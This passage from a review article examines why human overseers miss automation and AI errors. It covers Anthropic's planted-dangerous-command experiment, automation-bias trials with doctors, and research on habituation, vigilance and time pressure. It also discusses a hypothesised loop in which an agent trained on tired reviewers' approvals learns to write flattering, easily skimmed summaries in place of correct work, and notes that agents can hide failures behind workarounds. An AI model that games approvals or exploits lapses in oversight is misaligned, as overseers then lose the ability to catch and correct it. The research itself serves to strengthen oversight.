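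Bainbridge concluded that operators of industrial plants can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. In intermediate cases, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. The operator of the C-RAM gun has half a second to override it, which is well within the range that Bainbridge would have left to automatic protection.

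Good automation can also hide a problem until little time is left to respond. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. A coding agent that works around one error after another could similarly show the user steady progress until the workarounds fail together. People also need time to understand what a system is doing. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

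The same condition applies to training, over months instead of seconds. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation's staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, the staff must start 37% above it. Retraining that begins only after the checker has failed is too late for the errors that arrive before it takes effect.

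### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine several of these ideas into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of AI agents wears down the attention, judgment and skill that oversight needs, and that developers may then carry the effects into the next system through training. In the feedback loop they describe, a tired overseer approves plans that she would once have questioned. Developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent to earn more of them. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken her judgment further. Developers can cause this without intending to if they optimise for approval when they want correct work.

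An agent trained on a reviewer's approvals learns to avoid wrong actions only if she approves them less often than sound ones. The gap between the two approval rates equals the share of wrong actions she refuses minus the share of sound actions she refuses. If she refuses 60% of wrong actions and 5% of sound ones, the gap is 55 percentage points. If fatigue causes her to refuse only 10% of wrong actions, the gap shrinks to five points, and the agent may gain more from writing a persuasive summary than from doing the work properly.

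The evidence is stronger for some links than for others, and the loss of skill is among the best supported. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. The share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI-assisted detection. The study's design can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of the same problem, cites a study of high-school students who did better during practice with unrestricted AI access but worse in exams once they lost it.

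But the people in these studies used AI to do a task, while the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is about checking AI's work. A programmer who reads every change closely and works out why it is right may well keep her skill, or even improve it. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people lose skill when they stop doing the work and don't replace it with anything equally demanding.

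People also seem to reward the wrong qualities. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots validated users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. They also cite findings that users take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. These results make it plausible that an agent trained on approvals would learn to please, but most of them concern conversations, not decisions about whether to run a command.

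The link from tired approvals to training has the least support, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential". They show that developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by how users behave. They don't show that a developer has trained an agent on clicks at permission prompts, or that users' fatigue when clicking changed what the agent learned. They also note that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI models, which they take as a reason to doubt that human feedback can correct the systems. That shift would also weaken a loop that runs through human approvals. Researchers could test the loop by training two copies of an agent, one on the approvals of rested reviewers and the other on those of tired reviewers, and comparing how many planted errors fresh reviewers catch in each agent's work.

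Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Only studies that follow the same overseers over time could settle the matter. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include planted errors and regular work without AI.

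### What the models cannot settle

None of these models can predict how many prompts a person can read before her attention slips. Turan tried capacities of 10, 25 and 50 because nobody had measured the right one for reviewers of agent actions. The incentive calculation has the same weakness, because a user who has never encountered a dangerous action can only guess at *p*.

Researchers also cannot use the models to identify the cause of a decline they have observed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than rational trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But under the incentive calculation, if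 the code has improved, *p* has fallen, and a rational reviewer should read less as well as approve more. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, so they could not rule out this explanation.

The right remedy depends on why a reviewer approves prompts without reading them. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't help one who has learned from hundreds of harmless prompts that reading is a waste of time. That reviewer might start reading again if a filter removed most of the safe prompts. A reviewer who skips prompts because someone else bears the loss might need a larger stake in the outcome.

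## Experiments that plant an error and count who catches it

Researchers can rarely calculate a catch rate from records of ordinary work, because nobody knows for sure which proposals were wrong. A command that caused no visible damage may have been safe, or may have done damage that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers therefore replace some of the items a reviewer would normally see with planted errors.

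A good AI system makes few mistakes of its own, so researchers who wait for them, checking the right answers independently, need many readings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with help from an AI model that displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, a reader would see about one error in 40 cases and would have to read more than 500 to see 12. Researchers can also choose which cases get a planted error, while the machine's own errors may fall mostly on hard cases that a person working alone might also get wrong.

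The definition of a catch depends on the task. A programmer catches a dangerous command by clicking "no". In most of the medical experiments, a doctor catches the error only by reaching the right diagnosis, so a doctor who rejects the wrong suggestion but then makes a different mistake counts as a failure. The medical figures therefore need to be compared with how well the same doctors do without advice, but several of the experiments lack that comparison.

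### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous.

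The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six, which means that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
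|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, not six. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. However, a person who saw only the few actions that a classifier was unsure about might read them more carefully than these testers did.

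The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and refusing protects little if the machine is disposable, so they had little reason to read the prompt and less than a developer whose own source code is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody has measured either effect, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate among developers at work.

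Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment gives an average across testers and shows little about any one of them. The result would be much the same whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or every tester read one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but would have to change the job to fix the second.

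Anthropic also reports that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation or approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could a difference between testers. If half of them always caught 29% of dangerous commands and the other half always caught 5%, the average early on would be 17%. If only the less careful half clicked fast enough to reach 50 prompts, the catch rate after that point would be 5%, even though nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment of the swap. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by having every tester answer the same number of prompts and picking the position of the dangerous one at random.

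The comparison with the classifier also lacks a false-alarm rate, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Suppose ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of them stops about nine. If it also blocks 2% of the harmless commands, it stops about 200 of those, but if it blocks 0.1%, it stops only about ten.

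Finally, Anthropic sells the product and published the result in the post that announced auto mode as the new default. The post does not list the dangerous commands, and the choice matters because a classifier built to block destructive actions will do best on commands that look destructive. Small flaws in the design could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but an independent team would need to repeat the experiment with its own commands to find out how well the result holds for others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, advice that makes sense only if they read those changes far more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

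### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong suggestions, even though they have much more training for their task than a tester has for a stranger's code. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

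When the AI suggested the correct grade for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the correct grade in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced readers in 24.8% and very experienced readers in 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for further tests.

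These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion. A radiologist who would grade 60% of the images correctly on her own might grade 80% correctly with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered her score by 40 percentage points, although the gap between the two scores is 60.

Two other experiments had readers work both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 screening cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. The AI's omission was enough to lower sensitivity, without any false suggestion. A user might similarly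 overlook a deleted directory because the agent's summary didn't mention it.

The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a small effect on the very experienced readers, but they suggest that this group resisted the AI's false marks much better than the inexperienced readers did.

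### Training in AI literacy

Teaching doctors how AI systems go wrong might help them resist bad recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For 22 of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

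Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had unaltered advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, and all the cases were equally hard, the second group still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, so the scores don't show how many physicians read the wrong advice and rejected it, and how many never opened it.

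The trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from a person

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result may reflect the effect of wrong information in general rather than automation bias. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may follow it too. Both groups in Qazi and colleagues' trial had advice from ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group that worked without advice or received the same errors from a human.

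Let *U* be doctors' accuracy without advice, *M* their accuracy with wrong advice from a machine, and *H* their accuracy with the same wrong advice from a person. Then

harm from the wrong machine advice = *U* − *M*

part of the harm due to the source being a machine = *H* − *M*.

Qazi and colleagues estimated neither quantity, because they compared unaltered machine advice with partly wrong machine advice. They would need a control group that received the same wrong text attributed to a human expert to settle the objection. Another group given no advice would show how much harm the errors did in total.

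*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already compared machine and human labels on advice about chest X-rays. The researchers gave eight cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as the work of an AI system in half of the design and as the work of an experienced radiologist in the other half. For each participant, they picked two of the eight cases at random and gave wrong advice on them.

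Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. The radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it. Asking reviewers whether they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for planting errors and counting how many they catch.

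For wrong advice, the best available comparison supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. A non-significant difference may still be real, and a short diagnosis beside an X-ray is less persuasive than several fluent paragraphs of reasoning. The label did matter in a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

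A hospital needs only the catch rate to know whether its doctors will stop an AI system's errors, but the reason doctors miss errors matters more when choosing a remedy. If people follow wrong advice from any source, warnings about AI don't address the problem, and having doctors form their own view first may work better. Gaube and colleagues observe that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software can show its answer before they have looked. Even if its errors are no more persuasive than a colleague's, software can show doctors a suggestion at the start of every case.

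### An error that only the results reveal

Some errors aren't visible in any single proposal, and a reviewer can find them only by noticing how things turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 self-described physicians recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The participants imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 patients as highly or poorly sensitive to the drug. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both kinds of patient responded the same way.

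The first experiment, with 105 participants, used a drug that worked. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. In the second, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Poorly sensitive" patients |
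|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The participants acted on the labels and still believed them at the end. Their decisions made the error harder to find, because someone who withholds the drug from "poorly sensitive" patients rarely sees how those patients would have responded to it. Similarly, a user who refuses every action her software flags as risky never learns which were safe.

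Vinas and colleagues concede that this may have been reasonable deference rather than bias. The disease was fictional, so the participants' medical knowledge didn't help them, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In the first experiment, an average participant treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "poorly sensitive" ones. In samples that small, two identical groups can easily differ by 15 percentage points in recovery rate, so the participants had only weak evidence against a difference of the size they reported.

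Weak evidence is a less convincing explanation for why participants overrated the drug in the second experiment. On average, they treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups recovered at about the same rate. That should have been enough to rule out a highly effective drug. But Vinas and colleagues note that even when no AI is involved, people overrate useless treatments if most patients recover anyway. Some participants may also have misread the question and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%, close to the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments.

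No group of physicians received the same labels from a human source, so this study faces the same objection as the ChatGPT trial. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users, in a version of the task that did not present the classification as AI-based. This suggests that a wrong label can mislead people whether or not they think a machine produced it.

### Why the results differ

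The table compares the main experiments. The accuracy figures for the study by Gaube and colleagues are calculated from the shares of physicians who got neither, one or both of the misleading cases right.

| Experiment | Participants | Planted errors | What participants knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | Someone was evaluating them | Refused 13.6% |
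| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions, after ten correct ones | An AI was supposedly advising them | Right grade in 20% to 46% of misleading cases, depending on experience |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 cases | The supposed source, an AI or a radiologist | Right diagnosis in about 50% (radiologists) or 38% (others) of misleading cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, for half the physicians | How to evaluate AI output | Top diagnosis right in 76% of all cases, against 91% without planted errors |
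| Vinas and colleagues | 223 self-reported physicians | Meaningless labels on all 60 patients | Nothing about the AI's reliability | Treated patients according to the labels |

Expertise seems to help when it lets people work out the answer independently. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners on mammograms and brain scans, and radiologists resisted them better than other physicians on chest X-rays. When the disease was invented, participants' medical training gave them no knowledge to check the label against. People who approve an agent's commands in a project they don't know well, as Anthropic's testers did, may likewise struggle to spot errors. A developer who knows that `src` holds her source code can at least recognise the danger if she reads the path.

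Identifying which individuals are good at resisting is harder. Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of the radiologists got both misleading cases right and 28% got both wrong. Luck alone would put about 25% in each group if every radiologist had an even chance on each case, so the split is weak evidence that some radiologists resist better than others. A hospital that wanted to pick its best reviewers this way would have to plant many more than two errors per person.

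None of the experiments put a real patient or the participant's own work at risk. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but real work also brings interruptions and deadlines. Anthropic's method could in principle test this in real projects, because it changes only the text of a prompt and doesn't run the dangerous command. Planting wrong advice in real diagnoses is harder to justify, since someone would have to make sure no missed error reached a patient.

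The planted errors were also far more frequent in the medical experiments than a deployed system's errors are likely to be. In a 2026 breast-imaging experiment with six readers, the AI was wrong 30% of the time, the same share as in Dratsch and colleagues' test set. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers say their result shows the direction of the effect, not how often it happens in screening. Frequent errors could make readers more alert, in which case catch rates would be lower in practice. Anthropic's testers saw the fewest planted errors and had the lowest catch rate, but their task, training and stakes also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of frequency.

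People may do better with AI than without it even when they catch few of its errors. In the lung pathology trial, the model was wrong in 120 assisted readings, while in 477 a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. Even if every wrong prediction had misled the pathologist, the corrections would have outnumbered the new mistakes. Comparing these counts is not enough when one error can outweigh many small gains, as when a coding agent saves its user a minute on each of a thousand commands and then deletes her only copy of a database.

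The experiments provide the least evidence on whether expecting an error helps people catch it. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Vinas and colleagues think their participants probably assumed the AI had passed validation, and that a label such as "experimental" might have led them to give more weight to the recoveries they saw. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had learned that language models make mistakes, which is roughly the awareness the EU's AI Act calls for, but knowing this in general is different from expecting a mistake in the next case. A direct test would warn a random half of the participants that some of the advice is wrong, then compare how often each group catches errors and how often it rejects good advice.

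## Experiments on repetition, workload and time pressure

By the fiftieth prompt, a reviewer has seen the same dialog box many times and learned that most commands are harmless. She may also be tired or in a hurry. Any of these could explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. Experimenters try to separate the causes by varying one while holding the others constant. For example, they can mix new images in with repeated ones, because fatigue reduces attention to both, while habituation reduces attention only to the repeated images.

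### Repeated warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five days while a camera tracked their eyes. They viewed 260 images a day, for three seconds each, and rated the seriousness of every security warning. Forty warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty always looked the same, and the other twenty changed between appearances, with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of those were new each day.

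The participants' gaze paused an average of 9.1 times per warning on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell as a warning was repeated. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the team's statistical model, the number of pauses for varied warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly over the week.

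Unlike the scanner experiment, the second experiment gave participants requests to approve or refuse. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers, who in fact ran it and had checked that the apps were safe. The risky requests were therefore planted errors, and the share that students refused was a catch rate.

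Both groups of students began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%. The list of permissions differed from app to app in both groups. A coding agent's prompts are much like the warnings that always looked the same, since they show a different command each time in the same box.

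The experiment also helps to separate habituation from rational learning. Students who installed a risky app and came to no harm might reasonably have concluded that such permissions were safe, and had less reason to read the next list. But students in both groups could have reasoned this way, and the groups differed only in how the warnings looked. Habituation therefore explains the final gap of 21 percentage points, which rational learning doesn't easily explain. Rational learning could still explain some of the fall from 87% to 76% among students with varied warnings.

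Vance and colleagues left out the 32 students, of the original 134, who had dropped out early. If the changing warnings irritated some students into leaving, those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The evidence that a day's break made students more cautious again is also fairly weak. The result is significant under a one-sided test but narrowly misses the usual threshold under a two-sided one.

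There is wider evidence for habituation itself. Vance and colleagues summarise an experiment in which crowd workers clicked through a rapid series of dialogs, and only 14% noticed at once when the text changed. In another experiment, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change to a third.

The evidence for varying the appearance of warnings is narrower. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016), in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, found a similar benefit using eye tracking, as did Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, using five days of brain imaging. Largely the same researchers worked on all these papers, and the 2017 paper may describe the same scans as the 2018 one. In an older experiment by a different team, which Vance and colleagues also summarise, users ignored warnings in risky situations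 less often when the buttons changed places at random. Only the app-store experiment supports the claim that varied warnings still change what people do after several weeks.

### Long watches and rare targets

A supervisor on the loop may have the opposite problem, because nothing needs her attention for long periods. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s he had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report its rare double steps. They missed more of these as the watch went on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Later researchers have observed it in people who look for intrusions into computer networks, operate partly automated trains or monitor industrial processes, so it is among the best-replicated effects in this field.

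Mackworth's test combined a long watch with rare events, and rarity has an effect of its own. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Fading attention may contribute, but rarity would lead even a fully attentive reviewer to miss more. Suppose a command has a slightly suspicious feature that is *k* times as common among dangerous commands as among harmless ones, and let *w* again be the share of all commands that are dangerous. Then

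odds that this command is dangerous = *k* × *w* / (1 − *w*).

With *k* = 20 and half of all commands dangerous, the odds that the command is dangerous are 20 to 1, and the reviewer should refuse it. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, the odds are about 1 to 50, and she should approve it unless missing a dangerous command is at least 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A reviewer who applies this rule correctly will let some dangerous commands through because they look like the many harmless ones she has seen.

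In the app store, more than a third of the warnings contained a risky request. A user whose agent does something dangerous once in a thousand commands would probably catch a smaller share than the students did, even if her prompts kept changing appearance.

### Watching while doing something else

Mackworth's participants only had to watch the dial, but a supervisor usually has other work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at detecting its failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance.

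The contrast between the two conditions suggests that complacency depends on how people divide their attention. If each failure stays visible for ten seconds, an operator who checks the display every ten seconds will see them all, but one whose other work stretches the interval to 40 seconds will see about one in four. Operators have a reason to keep checking a system whose performance varies, but when its performance is steady, they gain more by attending to their other tasks. A user who answers email while an agent works steadily in another window is in the condition that produced the most misses.

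People can monitor poorly even when they have nothing else to do, as the vigilance experiments show. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task. One possible reason is that checking a machine's output can be demanding enough by itself.

People can also become less able to spot errors because they have relied on a machine to think for them. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, only the answer, or both. A later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), reports that participants in that study relied more over time on assistance that gave direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less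 able to detect even obvious errors.

This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but on a much shorter timescale. A coding agent that presents a finished change is closer to the answer-only chatbot than to the one that explains how to do the work. The evidence is weakest on whether reliance causes people to miss errors, because an experimenter can assign people to a type of chatbot but not to a level of reliance, and those who came to rely on it most may have been the least careful from the start. The finding that earlier reliance reduces later detection of obvious errors rests on this one line of work, so it needs independent replication.

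### Less time to decide

Time pressure can make people more accurate overall while they catch fewer of the machine's errors. Let *r* be the share of cases in which a person simply follows the machine, *a* the machine's accuracy, and *h* her accuracy when she works the case out herself. If she is equally good at the cases the machine gets right and those it gets wrong, then

overall accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

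share of the machine's errors she corrects = (1 − *r*) × *h*.

Suppose that time pressure makes an operator follow the machine in 80% of cases instead of 50%, and lowers her accuracy when she decides for herself from 80% to 70%. Her overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 90% if the machine is right 95% of the time, but falls from 70% to 62% if the machine is right only 60% of the time. In both cases, she corrects 14% of the machine's errors instead of 40%.

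Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found this pattern in a simulated drone task, in which participants looked for targets with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. In a related experiment, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry followed it and did at least as well as the aid. This better average performance is less reassuring when a reviewer's job is to catch the aid's rare mistakes.

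In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found both effects in the same people. Participants recruited online used logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen.

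| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average score with AI advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Flawed AI advice followed, when shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Seconds per alien with AI advice shown first | 76 | 41 |

Time pressure lowered the average score by 0.15 among people without AI but by only 0.03 among those who saw its advice first. An employer who looked only at speed and average scores would see work done nearly twice as fast and almost as well, but would miss that people followed more flawed advice. Half of that advice, though, was for an inferior medicine rather than a wrong one.

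The first experiment's results were less clear. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's advice first followed 56% of the flawed advice under time pressure and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who had already worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that they had learned to work quickly and kept doing so, although they had also had more practice by then, which could explain some of their speed. If the habit did persist, a reviewer who rushes to meet a deadline could keep rushing after it passes.

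Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who followed flawed advice more often in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. This supports the possibility that Anthropic's average combined results from careful and careless testers.

In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft reported an experiment with a task closer to answering an approval prompt. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Those with 12 seconds to decide detected fewer of the automation's errors than those with 25 seconds.

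*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, in which people answered short puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made its answers right or wrong at random. The first experiment had no time pressure. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In the second experiment, a correct AI made up for some of the harm from time pressure, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. The third experiment offered payment for correct answers and gave feedback, but the faulty AI still lowered accuracy.

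### When the first answer wins

With yes-or-no decisions, an experimenter can count how often a person follows the machine, but people can also follow it partway. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen, and half of the patches in each round had a time limit. A standard measure of how far someone moves towards advice is

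weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55%. She has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. If 40% was correct, the AI's advice has introduced an error of 15 percentage points. Under time pressure she might give it a weight of 0.7 and settle on 61%, an error of 21 points.

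Rosbach and colleagues found that in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice overturned an estimate that an expert had got right alone. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though with only 28 experts and 20 patches, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise. Time pressure did make the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI. Even then, their own first estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's. The AI improved their performance overall and reduced the harm from time pressure, as AI did for Swaroop and colleagues' participants.

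Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey, who observed less reliance when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered by themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. Having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, also cites evidence that people with more time were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's.

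The order in which the answers appear may explain part of the disagreement. People tend to stay close to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. Moving away from the anchor takes time and effort, so a person in a hurry may stop sooner. Time pressure would then favour the AI's answer if the person sees it first, and her own answer if she has already decided. This doesn't fit every result. Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice still followed slightly more of its flawed advice under time pressure, 44% compared with 36%. In an ordinary approval prompt, the agent's proposal always comes first, so anchoring predicts that time pressure will favour the proposal.

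Using automation more does not necessarily mean checking it less. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. A log of how often someone uses an AI tool would therefore be a poor measure of how uncritically they accept its output.

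### Students, crowd workers and professionals

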